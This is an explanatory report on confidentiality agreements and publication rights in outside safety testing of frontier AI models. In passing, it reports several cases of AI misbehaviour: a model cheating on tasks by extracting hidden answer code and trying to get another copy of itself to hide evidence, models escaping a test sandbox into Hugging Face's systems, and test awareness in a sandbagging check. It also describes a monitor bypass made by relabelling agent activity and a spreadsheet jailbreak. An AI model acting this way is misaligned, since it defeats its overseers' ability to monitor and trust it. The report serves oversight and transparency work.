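# Confidentiality agreements in AI safety testing: what the field loses, and how findings could be shared

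## Who holds confidential findings about AI systems?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bring in outsiders to look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before a model goes on sale. The outsiders usually work under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract or clause that forbids a party to reveal specified information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the practice as of December 2025 and found that developers and evaluators typically negotiate each contract separately, and that regulators and the public rarely see the terms.

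A finding is anything a tester learns about a system's safety. At first, only a small group of people know it, and they are not free to share it. The company that commissions or allows the testing is their client, and it often has a say in what they can tell others.

### Who does the testing

Outside evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that test its models or review its safety evidence. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much models can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. The AI Security Institute is part of the UK government.

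Developers want different things from outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes evaluations in which an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of a model. For GPT-5, these evaluations included tests of deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. Some teams got versions with fewer safeguards, and others could read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes while working towards an answer.

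OpenAI also hires outsiders to check its methods. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI showed reviewers its procedure and results, and changed the procedure after hearing their criticisms. In other cases, assessors re-run the developer's tests to check the results, as the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

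Subject experts know their field and don't need to know much about AI. OpenAI gave a panel of these experts a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, and asked them to work through biological scenarios they came up with themselves. They then scored how much the model's answers would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

Red teamers try to make a model fail or misbehave so that the developer can fix the weakness. Some work for evaluators and others on individual contracts. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two approaches to red teaming. A tester can take the model through the known steps of, say, a particular crime, or can give it a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. The work is slow, and testers usually try each scenario only once, so a red teamer can easily find a striking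 failure without knowing how often it happens.

Data workers label, rank, write or moderate the material that developers use to train and check their systems. Most work through a vendor, a company that supplies the labour, so they may be bound by two sets of confidentiality terms. Someone who reads model output all day will run into failures, even though nobody hires data workers specifically to assess safety.

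In some of these arrangements, the client pays the tester. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever the result, though some decline. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts model access and tokens (the units in which companies sell use of a model), according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

### What the contracts restrict

An NDA sets out which information is confidential and what the recipient may do with it. The agreement can cover what the tester works out alone, as well as what the client hands over, such as passwords, documents or an unreleased model.

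Some of that information may be a trade secret, meaning that it is commercially valuable because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A contractual duty of confidentiality can have an end date, but a trade secret stays protected for as long as it remains secret. A contract can say so explicitly, as OpenAI's published terms do.

Two further rights apply when a tester wants to publish. Publication approval lets the client read a report before release and refuse consent. METR (2026) worked on those terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its post opens by stating that the work took place "under a standard NDA" and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

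A redaction right is narrower than an approval right because the client can remove specified information but cannot block the rest. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any conclusion depended significantly on the missing material. Readers of the review therefore know where to be careful, but they get no such warning when a client refuses to approve a report, since the report is never published.

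### Four kinds of finding

It is easy to talk about "safety findings" as if they were all alike, but testers bring back quite different things.

A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports one finding, that the monitors covered only activity with the label of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Changing one setting changed the label, and the agent's activity then bypassed the monitors entirely. Anyone who knows about a failure mode like this can repeat it, so the knowledge is useful to both defenders and attackers.

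A measured test result consists of a number and the method used to produce it. For example, METR published a "50% time horizon" of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person that long. The uncertainty was wide, from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A figure like this is of little use to an attacker, but it may interest a competitor.

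Sometimes a tester finds a defect in the test itself. The Frontier Model Forum lists errors in how developers implemented a test, scoring methods with hidden biases, and results that change sharply when someone slightly rewords the question. A test can also run without errors but measure the wrong thing. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to find a hidden item on a target computer, and a reviewer may ask whether success shows real hacking ability or skill at puzzles. These defects concern the test more than any one product, and they matter to everyone who relies on it.

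Finally, there are incidents, which are events that caused harm or a breach, and near misses, which could have done so but did not. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sealed environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Near misses are easier to leave out of a public account than incidents. Charnock and colleagues foresee pressure on evaluators to omit them on the grounds that nobody was harmed, even when they exposed an important weakness.

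### How a finding reaches the public

Suppose an evaluator is testing a model three weeks before its release. The model refuses a request to help break into a computer network, but it complies in 31 of 40 attempts when a tester spreads the same request across the cells of a spreadsheet. The evaluator tells the developer that afternoon.

The finding could appear in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. The developer writes the card, so it can include or omit the spreadsheet trick without asking anyone. It can also choose how much detail to give, and might reduce the 31 successes to a sentence saying that external testers found weaknesses and the company addressed them. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, that cards often leave out methods, and that developers sometimes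 do not name the evaluators.

Alternatively, the evaluator writes its own report. If the client has publication approval, it can block the report or withhold consent until the wording changes. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators have published after its review, including METR on GPT-5 and Apollo Research on an earlier model, o1. With only a redaction right, the client could remove the explanation of how the trick works but would have to leave anything the contract doesn't let it redact. If the contract lets it redact any non-public information, the client could also remove the figure of 31 in 40.

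According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without needing their approval.

A research paper takes longer and usually makes a more general claim, perhaps that spreadsheets defeat the safeguards of five different models. Under OpenAI's published terms, even non-commercial research publication requires the company's prior written approval. If the evaluator tested all five models under similar contracts, it might need five approvals. It could instead repeat the experiment on models it can obtain without signing anything, but depending on its wording, a client's contract may not allow the evaluator to reuse a technique it discovered on that client's system.

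METR's record suggests that evaluation depends heavily on access. Of the fifteen evaluation reports that METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve came from partnerships with developers. The other three, which METR produced with no company involvement, all concern models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families.

An NDA can also forbid an evaluator to volunteer findings to a regulator, unless a whistleblowing law protects the disclosure. The client has less control when the law requires disclosure. OpenAI's terms, for example, permit disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the person disclosing must try to limit what they reveal and must let the company take part in the proceeding.

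The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now commits its signatories to independent external evaluation, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither requirement by itself makes the spreadsheet trick public, since a regulator may keep what it receives confidential.

The remaining route is a leak, in which somebody who knows about the trick tells a journalist or posts it online. An approval clause can't prevent this, but the client can limit how many people know about the trick. It can also sue after a leak or refuse the evaluator access to the next model.

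Evaluators themselves do much to restrict who sees confidential information. METR (2026) described its precautions in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model is meant. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model wrote. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and they learn not to confirm even that METR does *not* have access to a particular model, because that helps a listener narrow down the possibilities. An evaluator's other staff may therefore know as little about the spreadsheet trick as the public does.

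### Why clients ask for confidentiality

Clients give several reasons for confidentiality. A test report on an unreleased model can reveal what the product does and when it will launch, and competitors could learn from details of how the company trained it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cited commercially sensitive information about computing power and training, and said that other safety information could help malicious actors. The invented spreadsheet trick is an example, at least until the developer fixes it. Charnock and colleagues also note a legal risk, since a court may be able to compel disclosure of incident reports or board minutes once a company shares them with an evaluator. They add that companies worry about what an evaluator might uncover.

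### From early partnerships to the pledges of 2026

These arrangements are only a few years old. METR began as ARC Evals. On its home page, ARC Evals listed Anthropic and OpenAI as current partners and raised the possibility of one day certifying companies that committed to safety standards. The earliest entry in METR's list of evaluations, dated 17 March 2023, covers OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and METR classes it as a partnership.

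The contracts remained largely private until 19 November 2025, when OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, dated the same day, includes a notice about the NDA and OpenAI's approval.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies went further and backed embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within a developer and have access to its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI made his pledge on 12 September. Six days later more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed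 AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and be open about their findings, access and working terms.

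## What do testing contracts let evaluators publish?

In November 2025, OpenAI published three passages from its contracts with outside testers, calling them "illustrative excerpts from our agreements". They probably come from at least two contracts, because two of them bind a "Supplier" and protect "Confidential Information", while the third deals with a "Researcher" and "Proprietary Information". The researcher terms are considerably looser than the supplier terms, but OpenAI did not say which evaluators signed which.

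### What counts as confidential

As any NDA would, the supplier terms cover information about OpenAI's business, products and technology that the evaluator comes across during the work. They also cover the evaluator's own work product, which would ordinarily include its test results and report. Because the terms of the agreement are confidential too, an evaluator that signed it could not show readers the contract to prove how free it was to publish, unless OpenAI agreed.

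The evaluator must keep all of this in strict confidence and use it only to do the job. The duty doesn't cover information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator can show it already had, or that it received from someone entitled to pass it on.

A separate clause lets the evaluator use its work product for research, teaching or academic publication if the use is non-commercial, it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing. Read literally, the clause is circular, because the work product is itself confidential information. In practice, the evaluator can publish what OpenAI agrees to.

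The same clause makes the outputs of non-public models confidential, along with anything the evaluator "created or discovered" by using one. A model, version or snapshot counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date on which the evaluator proposes to publish. A finding from pre-release testing can therefore stop being confidential under this clause on the day the model launches.

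Under the researcher terms, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. Researchers can also publish non-commercial research with OpenAI's written approval, or without it if the results come from a generally available version of the technology. The supplier excerpts contain neither the time limit nor the exemption for released models. The full supplier contract might include them, since OpenAI replaced some of the text with an ellipsis.

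### One flaw in three versions of a model

The invented spreadsheet trick shows how much depends on which version of a model the evaluator was using.

Suppose first that the evaluator finds the trick in a model already on sale. The researcher terms let it publish the finding non-commercially without anyone's consent. The supplier terms require OpenAI's written approval, because the finding is work product, even though any customer with a spreadsheet could discover the same thing. The excerpts give no end date for that duty, but it would end if the trick became public some other way.

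If the trick turns up in a test version that OpenAI never releases, the supplier terms are at their strictest. Because the version never becomes public, its outputs stay confidential indefinitely, and OpenAI must consent to both the disclosure and its text. The researcher terms also require written approval, but only for two years, unless the information is a trade secret.

It is unclear how that time limit applies to an evaluator's own findings. The two years start at "the disclosure" of the information, which fits a document that OpenAI handed over better than a flaw that the evaluator found itself. OpenAI could also argue that an unknown weakness in an unreleased model is a trade secret, in which case the duty of confidentiality would not end after two years. Two years is also a long time in AI development. METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. If the two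 years had started then, they would have ended in September 2026, by which time METR had gone on to evaluate GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The public has the most at stake when a trick that the evaluator finds before release still works afterwards. If OpenAI releases the exact snapshot the evaluator tested, that snapshot stops being a non-public model on launch day, but the supplier terms still require approval to publish the finding because it is still work product. If OpenAI releases a later snapshot instead, the tested one never becomes public, and the evaluator's transcripts stay confidential even though the trick works just as well on the released product.

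Under the researcher terms, the evaluator can get around this by repeating the test on the public version and publishing the new results without approval. It probably cannot publish the old result or reveal that the flaw was detectable before launch.

Developers sometimes change snapshots during testing. METR received one version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that the later version was final, and warned it the next day that a bug might have affected the results.

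In none of these cases do the excerpts oblige OpenAI to give a reason for refusing, or to answer by any particular date.

### How OpenAI has used its approval right

Much of what the public knows about the review process comes from METR's footnotes. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described an "informal understanding" that OpenAI's reviewers would look for confidential material, not approve conclusions about risk. The review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. METR could also freely publish any part of the work that depended only on access that had since become public.

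In the same footnote, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR attached a nearly identical note to its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation seven months later. By then the two organisations had worked together several times, but METR was still relying on an understanding when it might have had a contractual right.

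In a comment on the web forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato listed what had been cut from the GPT-5 report of August 2025: some details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of the cuts affected the report's conclusions or tone.

The checklist is probably the most important omission. METR's assessment of GPT-5 relied partly on OpenAI's statements about how it had trained the model and what the model could do. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of the equivalent statements, including one that OpenAI had not trained the model in ways that would directly push it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR had not verified any of them. Readers who see only a summary have to trust both OpenAI's answers and METR's paraphrase.

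METR was one of the outside reviewers of the gpt-oss experiment, and its account is the most detailed description of an edit. OpenAI considered a recommendation in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk, proposed better ways to draw out or measure dangerous abilities, and was feasible for OpenAI to carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported in the model card that it had adopted nine. METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed.

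METR published the six urgent recommendations one by one, with OpenAI's response to each. For the other eleven, it mainly gave counts by type, though OpenAI explained in the model card which recommendations it applied and why. Several of the urgent ones concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in biology laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. This one test might therefore heavily influence whether a future model counted as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety policy treats a model as dangerous. METR asked for extra checks on the test, and OpenAI fixed a version that had overestimated performance and re-ran all the models.

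In the partly addressed recommendation, METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for the "High" label. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had set them. METR published all of this, including the criticism.

OpenAI asked for a change in this same passage. While discussing how OpenAI had followed up on the request for criteria, METR had mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI considers the content of its drafts confidential, so METR removed the reference. METR calls this its one material edit and says that its conclusions did not change. Readers know that the draft and the published paper differed on the one urgent question that OpenAI had not fully answered,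 but they can't find out how.

The need for approval has not stopped evaluators from publishing unflattering results, either. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported that the model cheated on test tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It cheated often enough to make the main measurement unreliable. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also described incidents, shared by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If OpenAI had used its review to protect its image, it would presumably have removed these findings first.

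That is decent evidence of how OpenAI has treated METR. But OpenAI approved all of these reports, so they cannot show how often it has refused approval. They also don't show how it treats evaluators with less standing.

### How other developers compare

OpenAI is the easiest company to criticise here because it published its contract clauses. For its rivals, the best comparison up to 2025 comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In November 2025 the institute reported what eight developers had disclosed about external testing, with much of the information coming from the companies' own survey answers.

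| Developer | What outside evaluators could publish | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction | Yes |
| OpenAI | Work done independently on a released model, without approval; pre-release work, only with approval | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No publication right described; company staff wrote the reports internally | No |
| xAI | Their own reports, after company review or possible redaction | No |
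| Z.ai | Their own reports, without approval once the model is out | Yes |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No external testing mentioned | No |

The Chinese company Z.ai had the most generous terms on paper. But unlike METR, the evaluator it named was a government body, an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

The phrase "company review and possible redaction" can cover a veto over publication as well as a right to redact. OpenAI used it in its entry, then explained that publications from pre-release testing need prior approval. Anthropic and xAI could have used the phrase the same way, so the table doesn't show whether either company held a veto in 2025.

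OpenAI's entry also helps with the first version of the spreadsheet trick. The company told the institute that evaluators could publish without approval if they independently tested the released model. This is consistent with the researcher terms, and also with the supplier terms if "independently" means outside the contract.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is the furthest from independent publication. Its outside testers chose their own methods, then gave the company their analyses and raw data. Company experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote them up internally. The company didn't name the testers, so readers would not have known whom to ask for a second account.

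### When the relationship itself is secret

An NDA can cover the fact that two organisations are working together, as well as what they find. The best-documented example involves a mathematics test.

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems it had built to measure the mathematical ability of AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, when the previous best was 2.0%. The same day, Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

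Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch was still finalising that set when it wrote the explanation. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

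Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Those details came out after a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors had not known about the funding. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and about OpenAI's access to the data.

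The more than 60 mathematicians who wrote problems for the test had signed their own NDAs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that these agreements covered only the secrecy of the problems. According to the LessWrong post, most of the mathematicians believed that only Epoch would use their work.

Epoch was partly responsible for the silence. It later acknowledged that its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, without naming the company, but it told only some of them. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

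Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. Besiroglu said the two sides had a verbal agreement not to train models on them, and Epoch's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch had not yet verified it independently. For the first weeks after the benchmark's release, though, readers believed that no AI company had seen the problems. A company that can test its models on the questions as often as it likes can use the scores to guide its research, even if it never trains on the answers. Readers needed to know about that access to judge what the 25.2% meant, and the contract stopped Epoch from telling them.

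Evaluators routinely keep their relationships with developers secret. At METR, only the researchers directly involved in testing a non-public model may know which developer supplied it. METR also tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. Except in official communications, staff should avoid blanket claims, such as that no company has anything close to a given ability.

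### An older complaint

Confidentiality restrictions on evaluators predate the most advanced models. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) surveyed people who checked automated systems such as hiring software and facial recognition, mostly for bias. Of 43 auditors asked to link to a description of their process, seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Several said client confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing. Sixteen of the 43 said they lacked the ability to publish an audit report. Yet 82% agreed in principle that auditors should make results, or at least some documentation, public.

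In one case from the period, HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, commissioned an audit from a consultancy called ORCAA and controlled the report. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of placing the final report behind an NDA, where readers could not easily compare it with the company's description.

The survey's definitions are still useful, although it is small and old and its respondents were mostly American. It classes an auditor as "third-party" only if the auditor has no contract with the company being audited, and calls contractors "second-party". AI developers now use "third-party" for any outside organisation, including one that has signed an NDA with an approval clause. Most of METR's published evaluations would not count as third-party under the 2022 definition.

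### Does confidentiality buy access?

Developers reply that without confidentiality they would share less. OpenAI says that it uses NDAs so that it can give assessors non-public information, and that its review protects accuracy as well as secrets. Outside researchers accept much of the premise. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists, and concluded that developers restrict access because of security concerns. The think tank RUSI published it with support from Google. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that an evaluator that can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to get round them, which would help an attacker if that knowledge leaked.

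Access improves the testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when good scores might block its release. The model answered correctly almost every time, which would have looked reassuring on its own. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

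A company can also invite plenty of outside testing while keeping its veto over publication. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) ranked OpenAI first of nine developers for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing".

METR has evaluated models both with and without the developer's involvement, so its record offers a rough test of the developers' argument. For its partnership with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the model's raw reasoning, a version with the safeguards removed, and information about incidents inside the company. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it received confidential information that helped it set an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might do over the following six months. In its three evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models without company involvement, METR couldn't ask the developer for any of this and had to wait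 until the models were released, but it was free to publish whatever it found.

Confidentiality and deeper access go together, but the comparison is limited because METR's list doesn't show whether it asked the Chinese companies for access or whether they refused. Some of what METR learned under NDA was also available without one. Once GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on sale, anyone with METR's tasks and enough money could have measured how long a task the model could handle. The partnership gave METR an earlier start and evidence about whether the model was hiding anything.

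The claim that review catches errors has weaker support. OpenAI did catch one when it warned METR about the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it did so on 12 November 2025, two days before METR sent it a draft report. Companies can give such warnings without a right to approve the report. In the gpt-oss review, the one material edit removed a reference because it was confidential, and METR does not suggest that the reference was wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on an auditor's conclusions, which would keep the benefit of review without giving companies a veto.

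The developers' case therefore supports secrecy about technical details much more strongly than it supports a power to block conclusions. Anthropic accepted a right to redact in 2026, and OpenAI itself was among the four companies that gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report* without a right of approval. Developers' willingness to give access therefore does not depend on having that right.

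## What becomes public when evaluators work inside the company?

In the autumn of 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI let outside evaluators work in their offices. Both companies also reduced their control over what the evaluators write. Under the supplier terms OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator needed written approval to publish anything. Under the new terms, the evaluator controls its own report, but the company can have certain information removed before publication.

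Embedded evaluators learn things that nobody could discover by testing a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint, the version of a model about to go on sale, could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model. Customers may still discover a flaw in a released chatbot if the company suppresses an evaluator's finding, but they cannot discover a problem in an internal training run, so a redaction there is much harder to make up for.

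### Anthropic's terms for METR

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September, and on 15 October the company announced that a METR team had started. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

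METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Dmytro Sizov, 2026) lists Anthropic's examples, which are customer data, material under lawyer-client privilege, and information about the architecture of its models. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

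That last right goes further than the one METR had when it reviewed the August risk report, because METR can now also say that Anthropic was wrong to remove something.

Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to several others, including Hugging Face. These other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it will show the material to outsiders and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. How much evidence they can publish with their conclusions depends on the redactions.

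### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended.

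Goodfire differs from the other groups. It studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo and Transluce have announced their terms in enough detail to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

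| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six staff, from October 2026 | Six staff for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools close to those of the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
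| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Employees' information needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | What kind of material is missing and whether the redaction was justified | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

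According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the organisation nor its staff are taking payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR accepted tokens but no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic, as is its usual practice.

If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it first raises the objection with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't work, it can go directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. At least one body outside OpenAI's management can therefore compare the redacted and unredacted versions, although it is part of the foundation and not a public body.

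The right to describe the limits may matter more than it sounds, because it lets readers see where an assessment is thin even when the missing information stays confidential. Under the 2025 supplier terms, the contract itself was confidential. Transluce has instead published a summary of its conditions before starting work, and will set them out again in its final report using a standard form from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the deal.

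### Results on models that nobody can buy

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and will be able to read its raw chain of thought. It has agreed in advance not to publish any results about such models, so OpenAI doesn't need to show that a particular number is sensitive, as it would for a redaction.

Suppose an internal model passes OpenAI's deception test, but Transluce reads the model's reasoning and concludes that the test missed half of the model's lies. Transluce can tell OpenAI and include the result in the version of its report for the Safety and Security Committee. For the public report, it has to look for the same weakness using a released model. It may well find it, since a badly designed test often works poorly on several models. But if only the newer model lies well enough to fool the test, the public report will be about older models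 that lie less skilfully. Transluce can tell readers that restrictions affected its conclusions, but not what the internal model did.

The public most needs information about the newest models, as an example from Anthropic suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that anyone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump in ability, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Once the scores of Anthropic's internal models are included, that reading no longer fits the data, and progress is plainly speeding up. If METR had worked under Transluce's restriction, it could not have published a result that rested on those scores.

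OpenAI also decides when a model stops being internal. If it released the deceptive model before Transluce published, the restriction would presumably no longer apply, but an evaluator on a six-week pilot cannot count on that.

### What employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo's agreement lets it talk to OpenAI researchers, but Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently.

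Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for nine days during a training run. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds there. But Apollo can see only the records the two sides have agreed on, and these might not include the relevant log. In that case, Apollo can't report the nine-day gap, but it can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

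A decent reason for such a rule is that employees misremember things, and one engineer may know only part of the story. Requiring a second source would deal with that problem, and Apollo's option of independent proof works in much the same way. But when no other evidence is available, the company under assessment decides whether its own employee's account can appear.

OpenAI also controls whom assessors can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research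 group Nightingale, said the interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

An employee deciding whether to approach an assessor will probably remember that on October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that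 the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public doesn't have the evidence to settle who is right. Either way, an OpenAI employee could conclude that talking to an evaluator can end a career if the company later objects to how the conversation took place. Under Apollo's terms, an employee without approval can have that conversation only if OpenAI knows about it. An employee with an awkward fact to report might sensibly keep quiet. Apollo would then never hear the fact, so it would have no refused attestation to disclose.

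The effect could be the opposite for employees on the approved list. They know the company has authorised the conversation, which gives them some protection if anyone later disputes whether they should have had it. Nobody has yet measured either effect. According to Mowshowitz, some former OpenAI safety researchers found the November conditions unacceptable.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

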